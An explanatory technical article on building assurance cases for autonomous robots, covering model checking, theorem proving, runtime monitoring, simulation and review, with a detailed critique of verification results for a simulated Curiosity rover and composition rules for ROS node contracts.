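# Combining Formal and Non-Formal Verification Evidence in an Assurance Case for Autonomous Agents

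## Kinds of verification evidence and what an assurance case does with them

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. Makers of cars, medical devices and nuclear equipment write them to show regulators that a product meets a safety standard. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice back more than fifty years. Autonomous agents are robots and programs that choose actions without a person directing each one. Assurance cases for them are harder to write because their parts need different kinds of checking.

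Formal evidence comes from a mathematical method and holds for every case of the model or program examined. Non-formal evidence comes from testing, simulation, field trials or human review, and covers only what somebody ran or read.

### A rover made of nodes

*Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a small planetary rover that has to drive from one inspection point to the next. A camera node interprets images, a planner works out possible routes, a decision-making agent picks one, and a motor interface sends the matching commands to the wheels.

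A node is a separate program in a robot built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework of libraries and tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. Nodes can run on one computer or several, and ROS 2's *Nodes* page advises that each should do one logical thing. They communicate mostly through named channels called topics. The planner publishes its routes to a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them, usually without any information about which node sent them. Engineers can therefore replace the planner without changing the agent. ROS also has services, which let one node request a computation from another, and actions, which do the same for long-running tasks.

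ROS enforces the type of each field in a message, so a field declared as an integer always holds an integer. According to ROS 2's *Topics* page, no automated mechanism enforces what the number means. If the camera node published distances in centimetres and the planner read them as metres, every message would pass the type check and the rover would misjudge the distance to every rock. Much of verification concerns errors like this, which can be found only when someone has written down what each part requires of the others.

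### Five ways of checking the parts

Model checking is an automatic search through every reachable state of a finite model for a violation of a stated property. The engineer supplies the model, often a state machine, and writes the property in a temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". For the rover's agent, the property might be that it never selects a route that misses the goal. The tool either reports that the property holds or returns a counterexample, the sequence of states that led to the violation (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016, *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*). *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes work by Dust and colleagues, who applied the model checker UPPAAL to ROS itself to look for overflowing message buffers and late responses.

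Each variable added to a model multiplies the number of states a model checker must explore, so engineers make the model more abstract, for example by replacing coordinates with a few named waypoints. A positive result then applies to the waypoints but not to what happens between them. Some tools avoid part of this loss by exploring the program's actual code, and *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis et al., 2021) cites satellite control agents that researchers checked in this way. These tools still need a model of the program's environment. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM compute how likely a property is to hold, but the accuracy of the result depends on the probabilities entered in the model.

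In theorem proving, the engineer describes the system and the property in logic, then proves that the system description implies the property, usually with software that checks each step. The proof does not enumerate states, so it can cover infinitely many cases. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier project where a model checker could not verify an inspection rover's planner on grids larger than four squares by four. A proof in the formal method Event-B covered grids of any size, but the team had to prove the property for a more abstract planner than the one in its design model. Proofs also take skilled labour. *Verification for space robotics* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues) summarises a survey of work on autonomous robots from 2007 to 2018 in which model checking appears 32 times and theorem proving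 three times, and attributes the difference to how hard theorem-proving tools are for non-experts.

A runtime monitor is a program that compares the messages of the running system with a formal property and reports violations. It needs no model of the terrain because the system is running in the real one. Its verdict covers only the run so far. ROSMonitoring, a framework for building such monitors, can also block a message that violates the property before it reaches its destination. The first version monitored only ROS topics, a 2024 update added services, and *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) deals with actions.

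The humanoid robot Robonaut2 shows why monitors are useful. Engineers had formally verified it, but aboard the International Space Station a fault occurred in which joint sensor readings looked the same as high-torque readings, and the control system froze until Houston sent instructions. Cardoso and colleagues report that researchers later wrote monitors small enough for the robot's limited hardware, and that these distinguished the faults correctly in trials on a unit on loan from NASA. However, a monitor that reads only messages can miss false ones. If the camera node publishes "path clear" when there is a rock ahead, the monitor has no other data to check the message against.

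Simulation testing runs the robot's real code in an artificial world. The engineer supplies scenarios and pass criteria and gets a verdict for each run. A simulator can include details such as wheel slip and sensor noise that would make a model too large to check, but it tries only some of the possible situations, whereas a model checker covers them all. Dijkstra described this limit in 1969, in a remark quoted in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025): "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026), a study of robot control software, found that simulation testing was often ad hoc and run by hand, and it treated a simulator configuration file in a project as a sign that some testing had probably occurred. Such a file is not enough for an assurance case, which needs a record of which scenarios ran, on which version of the code,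 and what counted as a failure.

Code review is the least technical of the five. Someone other than the programmer checks the source code against the requirements and produces a list of defects and an opinion on whether the code is fit for use. A good reviewer may notice the mismatch between centimetres and metres, or a requirement that nobody thought to write down, but another may miss both. No reviewer can follow every path through a large program.

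These results support different kinds of claims. A universal claim is that something holds in every case within stated limits. Model checking and proof establish universal claims within the limits of the model or program. A statistical claim is that something fails with at most a given probability, at a given confidence, for a named distribution. Tests can support a statistical claim if they are a random sample of the deployment distribution, the mix of situations that the system will meet in use. Suppose the rover completes $n$ independent missions without a collision. If the true chance of a collision per mission were $p$, the probability of this record would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, the upper bound on the collision rate at 95 percent confidence. A thousand missions without a collision therefore support a claim that the rate is at most 0.3 percent,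 and a claim of at most one in a million requires about three million such missions. If an engineer chose the scenarios by hand, the calculation does not apply, and the results show only that these runs passed.

Farrell and colleagues argued in 2019 against ranking a proof above any number of tests, because proof is usually feasible only for an abstraction of the system, while testing works on the code that will run. Someone comparing two pieces of evidence therefore has to consider what was examined to produce each one, as well as how strongly it supports the claim.

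| Method | Object examined | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite model, sometimes the code | Universal, for every reachable state of that model or code |
| Theorem proving | A model or specification in logic, sometimes the code | Universal, including unbounded cases |
| Runtime monitoring | The running system, through its messages | Observed, for the run so far |
| Simulation testing | The code, running in a simulated world | Observed; statistical if the runs are a random sample of the deployment distribution |
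| Code review | The code, as text | Judged |

### Contracts

To check the rover's nodes separately, engineers need a statement of what each node owes the others. A contract is a pair of statements about a component: what it assumes of its inputs and what it then guarantees of its outputs. Farrell and colleagues wrote one for the decision-making agent. The assumption is that every route in the planner's set contains the goal. The guarantee is that the chosen route belongs to the set and is shorter than every other route in it. With $A$ for the assumption on the inputs $i$ and $G$ for the guarantee on the outputs $o$, the general form is

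$$\forall i, o \cdot A(i) \Rightarrow \Diamond G(o)$$

where the diamond means "eventually". If the inputs satisfy the assumption, then sooner or later the outputs satisfy the guarantee.

Even this small contract has gaps. When two routes tie for shortest, no choice satisfies the guarantee, since neither is shorter than the other. When the planner returns no routes, the assumption still holds, because any statement about every member of an empty set is true, but the agent has nothing to choose from. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that deliberates for an hour complies, though Luckcuck and colleagues expect developers to tighten the timing later. A proof that a node meets a badly written contract is worth little, and Luckcuck and colleagues warn that contracts need validation against the system's actual requirements.

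In return, contracts let people divide the verification work. A tester can derive scenarios for the camera node from its contract while a colleague model-checks the agent against a different contract, and neither has to understand the other's tools. Contracts can also save a lot of time. In a flight-control study that Cardoso and colleagues review, verifying an autopilot component in one piece was still inconclusive after an hour, while verifying it using contracts took 80 seconds. Deriving a claim about connected components from their separate contracts also requires a rule of inference, called a composition rule.

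### From results to an argument

An assurance case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The evidence can be a test log, a proof or a reviewer's report. These documents grow long: Yu and colleagues mention that the case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Many engineers therefore draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s and which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines. It has six core elements, here with examples for the rover:

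- Goal: a claim, such as "the rover does not hit obstacles in the test yard".
- Strategy: the reasoning that links a goal to the smaller goals beneath it, such as "argue over each of the four nodes".
- Solution: a reference to an item of evidence, such as the model checker's report on the agent.
- Context: information that fixes the scope or terms of a claim, such as a map of the yard.
- Assumption: a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, such as "nobody enters the yard during a mission".
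- Justification: the author's reason for a claim or a strategy, such as a safety standard that permits the approach.

When an author places two smaller goals beneath a larger one, they assert that if both are true, the larger one is too. The notation only records this assertion, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. Assumptions need particular care because each applies to the entire argument below the point where the author attaches it. If the model checker's model assumes that the rover's battery never runs out and the diagram omits this assumption, the reader sees a broader claim than the evidence supports.

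A formal verification result usually appears near the bottom of an assurance case. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) start with the claim that the software meets a requirement, support it with the claim that a named method verified the requirement, and attach the tool's result to that second claim. They point out that teams commonly run the verification outside the process that maintains the case. A change to the software then doesn't trigger a new run, and the case can keep citing a result about an earlier version.

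### Why one method does not suffice

*Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher, 2018) gives two general reasons for combining verification methods in robotics. First, verifiers often leave the robot's surroundings out of a formal model or assume they are fixed and known in advance, which is not true of a real site. Adding the missing detail tends to make the model too large to check. Second, a vision component calls for testing, a learning component for statistical analysis and a decision-maker for model checking, and one robot may contain all three. Most of the paper is about combining formal methods with one another, but it also calls for testing and simulation alongside them, and it proposes starting with ROS nodes that have assumptions and guarantees.

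Webster and colleagues, whose work the 2018 paper cites, had already combined model checking, simulation and physical experiments to verify a robot that hands objects to a person. They found that no single technique was adequate to cover the whole system in practice, and they described a trade-off between realism and coverage. Model checking is exhaustive but uses a simplified model, simulation samples cases from a more detailed one, and physical experiments are the most realistic but cover the fewest cases. Using all three also helped the team correct its models when the methods disagreed about the same requirement.

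That benefit depends on applying several methods to the same requirement. The rover's case usually applies one method to the camera node and another to the agent, so no result checks any other. In 2019 Farrell and colleagues tried to express the combined confidence as a number. They listed three categories of method against the four nodes, counted nine applicable pairings out of twelve, and arrived at 75 percent. This tally cannot serve as a probability that the rover is safe. A single test counts as much as a full proof, and a team that skipped the camera node altogether would still score 67 percent, even though its rover might not detect rocks. Farrell and colleagues proposed the measure tentatively and said they would look further into whether it was suitable.

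A study of a simulated Curiosity rover showed that a suitable method can be applied to each part of a system, but it left combining the results to later work. In 2021, Cardoso and colleagues still described combining component results into guarantees about the whole system as an open problem. The top goal of an assurance case is a single claim about a whole machine. The evidence for the rover may include a universal claim about a model of the agent, a statistical claim about the camera node and a reviewer's opinion of the motor code. An engineer then has to determine what these three together justify claiming about the rover.

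## Four verification techniques on a simulated Curiosity rover

In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) applied such a mixture of methods to a more realistic robot than the four-node example. They took a simulation of Curiosity, the NASA rover that has explored Mars since 2012, and added a program to make its high-level decisions. They model-checked this program, proved properties of how it responds to its surroundings, model-checked the messages to the motors, and ran monitors during the simulation.

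Ground control makes most of the real Curiosity's decisions, and a message between Earth and Mars takes 4 to 24 minutes. An autonomous rover could work much faster, but its operators would first want evidence that it decides well. The only autonomous component in the original mission was AEGIS, which picks targets for a spectrometer. According to the later book chapter by Cardoso and colleagues, engineers tested AEGIS extensively in simulation and on Mars, but no formal verification of it is public.

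### The rover and its mission

The Construct, a ROS teaching website, used data and 3D models released by NASA to build a ROS version of Curiosity, although the real rover does not run ROS. The simulated rover runs in Gazebo, a 3D simulator with physics engines, and includes the chassis, six wheels with their suspension, an arm with four joints, and a mast with two joints and a camera. It has no weather sensors, so the wind readings in the study presumably came from values the team supplied.

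The rover's mission is to patrol waypoints whose coordinates the team gave it in advance. It starts at the origin, *o*, waits for confirmation that its wheels, arm and mast are ready, and then visits *A*, *B* and *C* in a repeating loop. If radiation at a waypoint is high, the rover should skip that waypoint until the level falls. To collect data, it has to open its arm and mast, which is unsafe in strong wind. The team did not model battery power, assuming the rover always had enough to drive and operate its equipment.

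Three pairs of nodes connect the agent to the motors, one pair each for the wheels, the arm and the mast. In each pair, a client node receives the agent's command and sends it as a goal to a server node, which carries it out and returns a result. In the original simulation, a human driver gave the commands through ROS services. The team replaced the services with ROS actions because a client can receive feedback on an action while it runs and can cancel it.

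A command to the wheels is either a waypoint, for which a ROS library plans the path, or a direction with a speed and a "distance", which is actually the number of seconds the rover drives before stopping. The rover therefore travels less far in loose sand than on rock when given the same direction, speed and "distance".

### An agent with explicit beliefs

The team wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a programming language based on the belief-desire-intention model. A belief is an entry in the program's database about the agent or its surroundings, and it may be false. A desire is a goal state, and an intention is a course of action the agent has selected to reach one. On each cycle, the program updates its beliefs from incoming messages, generates options, selects an intention and outputs an action.

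Programmers specify the agent's behaviour as plans, each with a trigger, a guard (the conditions under which the plan applies) and a body of steps. The book chapter describes a variant of the mission with four waypoints, *A* to *D*, and gives the plan for leaving *A*. The plan starts when the program adds the belief that a movement is complete. Its guard requires the agent to believe that the rover is patrolling *A* and that it is time to turn towards the next waypoint. Its body includes closing the mast.

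Rules in this form let an engineer trace any action back to the plan and beliefs that produced it. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) recommends such programs for the high-level decisions of safety-critical systems, and machine learning only for tasks that suit it better, such as classifying images.

Gwendolen runs on Java, while ROS nodes are usually written in C++ or Python, so the rosbridge library carries messages between them. The agent has four actions: drive in a direction, move to a waypoint, open or close the arm, and open or close the mast.

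### Model checking the agent

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for agent programs. It runs the program on a special Java virtual machine that can return to earlier choice points, and so explores every possible execution. This is usually much slower than checking a separate model, but the result applies to the program that will actually run. For waypoint *A*, the team verified this property:

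$$\Box\,(\mathcal{A}_{\text{rover}}\ \textit{move\_to\_waypoint}(A) \rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathcal{B}_{\text{rover}}\ \textit{at}(A))$$

The box means "always", $\mathcal{A}$ marks an action of the agent and $\mathcal{B}$ marks a belief. The formula means that whenever the agent executes the action of moving to *A*, it will eventually believe it is at *A*. AJPF's property language has no variables that range over waypoints, so the team needed separate copies of the property for *B* and *C*.

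The property does not establish that the rover reaches *A*. The wheels could slip and leave the rover five metres short while the wheels server reports that the movement is complete. The agent would then add the belief that it is at *A*, and the property would hold even though the rover is in the wrong place. In the chapter's variant, the agent eventually believes that it is *patrolling* *A*, which describes its current task more than its position.

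The use of beliefs is deliberate. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) argues that nobody can verify with certainty what an action will do in the physical world. A model that includes the world must make assumptions about it, and these can end up so deep in the model that users never see them. The paper therefore replaces the safety property $\Box\neg\textit{bad}$, "nothing bad ever happens", with $\Box\,\mathcal{B}_{\text{agent}}\neg\textit{bad}$, which it explains as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Taken literally, the formula is stronger, because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. The paper states explicitly that any guarantee obtained this way concerns the system's decisions and not its external effects.

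Sometimes people need a guarantee about an agent's decisions. If an agent replaces a human pilot, a regulator may want to know whether it makes acceptable decisions given the information from its instruments. Luckcuck describes work by Webster and colleagues that used AJPF to check the agent of a pilotless aircraft against the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air. But the top-level claim in a rover's assurance case is likely to be about where the rover goes. A result about the agent's beliefs supports that claim only alongside evidence that the beliefs are accurate. Luckcuck points out that such checks assume correct sensors, and suggests using runtime monitoring as well.

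The word "eventually" introduces another assumption. If a wheel jams on the way to *A*, the agent should never believe that it has arrived, and the property should fail. The property can hold in every execution only if the checker assumes that movements succeed or the agent adds the belief without waiting for confirmation. Cardoso and colleagues do not specify which applies. The method of Dennis and colleagues would make this explicit, because the model checker tries every combination of incoming information and engineers then state any hypotheses about the environment that a property needs.

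For a later rover, Luckcuck and colleagues expressed "at waypoint *i*" as two beliefs, that the rover was going to *i* and that the movement software had reported success. This shows that the position depends on the movement software's report, which can still be wrong. AJPF also has an operator for what is true in the agent's environment, but during a check that environment is another program, so a property that used the operator would describe that program rather than Mars.

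### Proving properties of the interface in Dafny

AJPF's property language is built mainly around an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions, and the team chose another tool, Dafny, to verify the interface between the agent and its environment. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the team used it to model how the agent responds to its inputs. A programmer states what must be true before and after each method runs, and Dafny turns the program and these conditions into formulas for the automatic theorem prover Z3. If Z3 proves them all, the conditions hold for every input the model allows.

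One of the verified conditions concerns start-up:

$$\neg(\textit{wheelsready} \wedge \textit{armready} \wedge \textit{mastready}) \Rightarrow \textit{actions} = [\,]$$

The three names on the left are flags that the wheels, arm and mast modules set when they are ready. If any flag is false, the agent's list of selected actions is empty. A program that never selected an action would also satisfy this, so the condition prevents a premature start but does not show that the rover ever starts.

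Another condition applies to the method that classifies the surroundings of a waypoint, where *e* is the resulting status:

$$\textit{windspeed} < 5 \,\wedge\, \textit{radiation} < 5 \;\Rightarrow\; e = \textit{Fine}$$

If wind and radiation are both below 5 (the paper gives no units), the method must return "Fine". The condition places no restriction on the answer when either reading is high, so a method that always returned "Fine" would satisfy it. To keep the rover out of danger, engineers need the converse:

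$$e = \textit{Fine} \;\Rightarrow\; \textit{windspeed} < 5 \,\wedge\, \textit{radiation} < 5$$

The paper does not print this converse. The team says its method checks both readings, so the method may well satisfy the converse, but the printed condition is not evidence that it does.

The team also proved a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass through a loop:

$$\neg(\textit{current} = B \,\wedge\, \textit{env} = \textit{Radiation})$$

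The invariant is that the rover is never at *B* while the recorded status of the environment is "Radiation". It resembles the missing safety property but depends on the same classification. If *env* holds the classifying method's result, as its name suggests, a method that always returned "Fine" would make the invariant true however much radiation there was at *B*.

The result also depends on how the model treats radiation. One of its methods describes how the level at *B* decays over time. If the level can only fall, a rover that arrives when *B* is safe will remain safe there, but the proof would not cover a burst of radiation that begins after the rover arrives. None of the printed properties forbids opening the arm or mast in strong wind, which the mission description calls unsafe.

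The Dafny model is also a different program from the Gwendolen agent. AJPF checked the agent code that controls the rover, while Dafny checked a separate description of how the agent should respond to its inputs. The study does not prove that the model and the agent always make the same choice.

### Checking the messages to the motors

The client and server nodes needed another method because AJPF can check only agent programs. Cardoso and colleagues also considered it infeasible at the time to formally verify the system's C++ and Python code. They described the nodes in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation for the order in which events can occur. For example, the CSP process $a \rightarrow b \rightarrow \textit{SKIP}$ performs event *a*, then event *b*, and then terminates. The team wrote one file for each client-server pair and another for the behaviour that all action servers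 share, and checked the files with FDR4, a model checker for CSP.

They verified that a goal from a client starts running on the correct server, and that a client that sends a goal eventually receives a result. They also verified the whole exchange with the agent: after it instructs a client, the server informs it that it is ready, and the agent eventually receives a result. For the arm, the paper prints this process:

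$$\textit{send\_goal\_arm}?\_ \rightarrow \textit{executeGoal.arm} \rightarrow \textit{SKIP}$$

The question mark and underscore stand for a goal with any content. In this process, the arm client sends a goal, the arm server executes it, and the process ends. The printed process has no event for a result, although the paper presents it as its example of a client receiving one. It is closer to expressing the claim that the goal runs on the correct server.

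The team built the CSP model from the ROS code, so its fidelity to the code is a further assumption. If the modeller missed a branch in which a server stops without replying, FDR4 would still report success. Messages can likewise be lost in the model only if someone included that possibility, because a CSP event is a single step that sender and receiver take together.

A result can also indicate failure. The movement software on Luckcuck and colleagues' later rover returns one number when a movement succeeds and another when it fails. FDR4 can therefore verify that the arm client always receives a result even if the arm never opens.

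### Monitoring the assumptions of the Dafny model

The Dafny proof is about a model, so the team used ROSMonitoring to compare some of its conditions with the running simulation. The monitor reads wind speeds, radiation levels and the resulting status, and checks them against a specification in a dedicated monitoring language. Written in temporal logic, the property is roughly this, with *w* for wind speed and *r* for radiation:

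$$\Box\,(w \geq 0 \,\wedge\, r \geq 0) \;\wedge\; \Box\,(w \leq 4 \,\wedge\, r \leq 4 \Rightarrow e = \textit{Fine})$$

The monitor checks that neither reading is ever negative and that the status is "Fine" whenever both are at most 4. A negative wind speed would indicate a broken sensor or a corrupted message, and a proof that assumed sensible readings would not apply to that run. Dafny had already proved the condition on "Fine" for the model, but checking it again is useful because the running code might not match the model. Like the Dafny condition, the monitor's condition doesn't restrict the status when either reading is above 4, so code that always returned "Fine" would pass both checks.

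The thresholds also differ slightly. The Dafny condition covers readings below 5, and the monitor covers readings up to 4. These are equivalent for whole numbers, but at a wind speed of 4.5 the Dafny condition can require "Fine" while the monitor does not check it. A wind sensor stuck at 2 during a storm would not trigger a violation either.

*ROSMonitoring* (Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020), a companion study on the same simulation, used a monitor to block dangerous commands to the wheels. The monitor discards commands to turn at speeds above 10 or to move forward or backward at speeds above 15. The researchers chose these limits by testing, to stop the rover from rolling over. The rule for reversing accepts any value up to 15, but the book chapter by Cardoso and colleagues specifies negative speeds for driving backwards. If commands follow that convention, a reverse speed of −40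 satisfies the rule and reaches the wheels, which is the same kind of error as the mismatch between centimetres and metres.

A monitor that blocks messages can also undermine another technique's findings. The CSP check established that an instruction from the agent eventually produces a result. If a monitor discards the instruction before it reaches the wheels client, no result follows, so the check doesn't cover the monitored rover unless the CSP model includes the monitor. ROSMonitoring can publish a warning when it finds a violation, and the agent could use this to change its plan, but someone would have to write that behaviour and check it too.

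### Four results in different terms

To combine these results, an engineer has to relate the terms each check uses to describe the rover. The table lists each check's nearest equivalent to the simple fact that the rover is at *B*.

| Check | Object examined | Terms of the property | Nearest equivalent of "the rover is at *B*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF | The Gwendolen program | Beliefs and actions | The agent believes *at(B)* |
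| Dafny | A model of the agent's responses | Flags and program variables | The variable *current* equals *B* |
| CSP with FDR4 | A model of the client and server nodes | Events | The wheels client receives a result |
| ROSMonitoring | Messages in one run | Sensor readings and a status | None in the printed property |

Suppose an assurance case for this rover included the claim "the rover does not enter *B* while radiation there is dangerous". None of the four results establishes this. An engineer who wanted to derive it from them would also have to show that:

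- the radiation reading for *B* is accurate and up to date;
- the classification is never "Fine" when that reading is high;
- the Gwendolen agent avoids *B* whenever the Dafny model does;
- the rover goes where the agent sends it, and does not stray into *B* on its way to *C*.

Proving the missing converse in Dafny would deal with the classification. The sensor's accuracy and the rover's path depend on the physical world, so checking them requires calibration and driving tests. Showing that the agent matches the Dafny model requires either a proof that relates the two programs or many tests that compare their choices.

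The simulation could have supplied some of this non-formal evidence, and Cardoso and colleagues list simulation-based testing among their methods. But they do not report how many runs they made, which scenarios they used or how many failures occurred, so the study does not support a statistical claim about the rover. They describe the combination as a basis for assurance, but they did not draw up an assurance case with a top-level claim and an argument from the four results to that claim.

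Cardoso and colleagues left linking the results to future work. They aimed to develop a framework in which results from one technique could guide the use of the others. Later in 2020, *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, by Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, gave rules for combining the contracts of connected components. *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, by Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, addressed verification and assurance together on a different inspection rover.

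## Deriving a system property from the contracts of its nodes

Cardoso and colleagues used the 2020 rules to link three components of a rover in sequence: a detection component that reports obstacles, a planner that computes routes around them, and an agent that picks the shortest route. By applying one rule twice, they derived that if the detection component receives valid input, the agent eventually returns the shortest path to the goal. They expected to test the detection component rather than prove anything about it, because it might contain a learned part, but the derivation uses its contract in the same way as the proved ones.

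Luckcuck and colleagues have since turned these rules into a method for whole ROS systems, which the journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* published in August 2026. Their main example is a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled rover that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. The method has five steps:

1. Reduce the ROS graph, which shows every node and the links between them, to a smaller system model.
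2. Write a contract for each node in the model.
3. Combine the contracts with composition rules to derive properties of the whole system.
4. Verify that each node meets its contract, with whatever technique suits that node.
5. Generate runtime monitors from the contracts.

Engineers can do the last two steps in parallel, and they often have to go back to earlier steps. For example, if two contracts do not fit together in step 3, they have to rewrite one of them.

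### From the ROS graph to contracts

A ROS tool draws the graph automatically, but the result is often too large to reason about. Engineers remove nodes that don't affect the properties of interest and nodes from libraries with a good record. They merge related nodes and add any programs that run outside ROS. For the Jackal, this left four nodes. Localisation estimates the rover's position, Navigation drives the rover to given coordinates and reports arrival, Radiation Sensor grades the radiation as green, orange or red, and Agent decides where to go and when to inspect. Every removal adds an assumption to the safety argument. If a trusted library fails, the derived property can fail too, and no contract in the model covers the fault.

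Engineers write the contracts in the ROS Contract Language (RCL), which Luckcuck and colleagues designed for this purpose. An RCL contract lists a node's inputs and outputs, the ROS topics that carry them, and the node's assumptions and guarantees. The assumptions and guarantees are written in first-order logic, which can express "for every waypoint" and "there is a waypoint". Standard rules relate messages to the variables in a contract. For example, a number in a message becomes a number in the contract, and the string "red" becomes an element of the set {red, orange, green}. The Jackal's command messages needed a special rule because they identify a waypoint by number, while the contract uses coordinates. No tool checks that the program follows these rules.

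The Agent's contract assumes only that the radiation status is red, orange or green. Its guarantees are:

- **Next waypoint:** if the rover is at waypoint *i* and has inspected it, and the radiation is not dangerous, the command is to move to waypoint *i* + 1, or to the exit if there is no such waypoint.
- **Inspection:** if the rover is at waypoint *i* and has not inspected it, the command is to inspect it.
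- **Exit:** if the radiation is dangerous or there are no more waypoints, the command is to move to the exit, which is waypoint 0.

The formula for the exit guarantee does not match this description. With *wayP* for the function that gives the waypoint number at a pair of coordinates, it amounts to:

$$\forall i \in \mathbb{N} \cdot (\textit{status} \in \{\textit{red}, \textit{orange}\} \,\vee\, \neg\exists x, y \cdot \textit{wayP}(x,y) = i+1) \Rightarrow \textit{command} = \textit{move}(\textit{exit})$$

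The formula doesn't restrict *i* to the rover's current waypoint, so it must hold for every *i*, including 12. There is no waypoint 13, so the condition is always true for *i* = 12, and the agent must always head for the exit, even at the start of a mission with no dangerous radiation. At an uninspected waypoint, the inspection guarantee requires a different command, so no agent could satisfy the whole contract.

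Adding the condition that the rover is at waypoint *i* would fix most of this. The contract would still require two commands at once when the rover reaches waypoint 12, which it has to both inspect and leave. The properties that the team model-checked for the Agent avoid this conflict. They name waypoint 12, and each has its own "eventually", so the Agent can inspect first and leave afterwards. The model checker therefore verified something other than the printed contract.

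### The composition rules

Luckcuck and colleagues define what a contract means using streams of messages. A node takes the first item from its input stream. If the item satisfies the assumption, the node eventually adds to its output stream an item that satisfies the guarantee. For simplicity, they let a node consume one item at a time and produce at most one in return.

In the rules below, node *k* has inputs $i_k$, outputs $o_k$, assumption $A_k$ and guarantee $G_k$. The lines above the bar are premises and the line below it is the conclusion. The symbol $\vdash$ marks a side condition, which the engineer has to prove.

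Rule R1 covers nodes in a sequence:

$$\frac{\begin{array}{ll}\forall i_k, o_k \cdot A_k(i_k) \Rightarrow \Diamond G_k(o_k) & (k = 1, \dots, n)\\ o_k = i_{k+1} & (k = 1, \dots, n-1)\\ \vdash \forall o_k, i_{k+1} \cdot G_k(o_k) \Rightarrow A_{k+1}(i_{k+1}) & (k = 1, \dots, n-1)\end{array}}{\forall i_1, o_n \cdot A_1(i_1) \Rightarrow \Diamond G_n(o_n)}$$

If every node meets its contract, each node's output is the next node's input, and each guarantee implies the next assumption, then a valid input to the first node eventually leads to an output that satisfies the last node's guarantee. When the first input satisfies $A_1$, the first output eventually satisfies $G_1$. This output is also the second node's input, and $G_1$ implies $A_2$, so the second output eventually satisfies $G_2$. The same step repeats along the chain, and because successive uses of "eventually" combine into one, the last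 output eventually satisfies its guarantee.

An engineer can find mismatched contracts by checking R1's side condition. Suppose a detection node guarantees that it reports every real obstacle, while the planner assumes that every reported obstacle is real. A detector that reported obstacles everywhere would meet its contract, but its output would violate the planner's assumption. The guarantee does not imply the assumption, so the engineer cannot apply R1 until someone changes one of the contracts.

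Rule R2 covers a node whose output branches to several others:

$$\frac{\begin{array}{ll}\forall i_k, o_k \cdot A_k(i_k) \Rightarrow \Diamond G_k(o_k) & (k = 1, \dots, n)\\ o_1 = i_2 \cup \dots \cup i_n & \\ \vdash \forall o_1, i_k \cdot G_1(o_1) \Rightarrow A_k(i_k) & (k = 2, \dots, n)\end{array}}{\forall i_1, o_2, \dots, o_n \cdot A_1(i_1) \Rightarrow \Diamond G_2(o_2) \wedge \dots \wedge \Diamond G_n(o_n)}$$

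Here the first node's guarantee must imply the assumption of every node that receives part of its output. If the first node's input is valid, each receiving node eventually meets its own guarantee, though not necessarily at the same time as the others.

Rule R3 covers the reverse arrangement, in which one node takes its input from several:

$$\frac{\begin{array}{ll}\forall i_k, o_k \cdot A_k(i_k) \Rightarrow \Diamond G_k(o_k) & (k = 1, \dots, n)\\ i_n = o_1 \cup \dots \cup o_{n-1} & \\ \vdash \forall i_n, o_1, \dots, o_{n-1} \cdot G_1(o_1) \wedge \dots \wedge G_{n-1}(o_{n-1}) \Rightarrow A_n(i_n) & \end{array}}{\forall i_1, \dots, i_{n-1}, o_n \cdot A_1(i_1) \wedge \dots \wedge A_{n-1}(i_{n-1}) \Rightarrow \Diamond G_n(o_n)}$$

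The sending nodes' guarantees only have to imply the last node's assumption when taken together. R3 also assumes that outputs persist once a node has produced them, although its formulas do not state this. Without this assumption the rule fails, because $\Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q$ does not imply $\Diamond(p \wedge q)$. For example, a position report might arrive and expire before the radiation reading appears, so the receiving node would never have both at once. If outputs persist, all of them are available from some time onward. Luckcuck and colleagues leave it to the user to ensure that outputs persist.

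Rule R4 covers loops. Luckcuck and colleagues derive it from R1, R2 and R3 by applying them to the nodes in a loop and combining the results. They assume that every node finishes with a correct result for each input. To show that a property holds however many times data goes round a loop, an engineer usually needs a loop invariant, like the one in the Dafny model of Curiosity. Luckcuck and colleagues leave a general way of finding such invariants to future work.

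### A derivation for the nuclear rover

Luckcuck and colleagues work through one derivation in full. The Agent receives input from Navigation and Radiation Sensor, so they use R3 with these contracts:

| Node | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation (*N*) | There is exactly one estimated position | It reports that the rover is at (*x*, *y*) exactly when the command is to move to (*x*, *y*) and the estimated position is (*x*, *y*) |
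| Radiation Sensor (*R*) | The reading *r* is not negative | On a command to inspect waypoint *i*, it marks *i* as inspected and grades *r* as green below 120, orange from 120 to below 250, and red from 250 |
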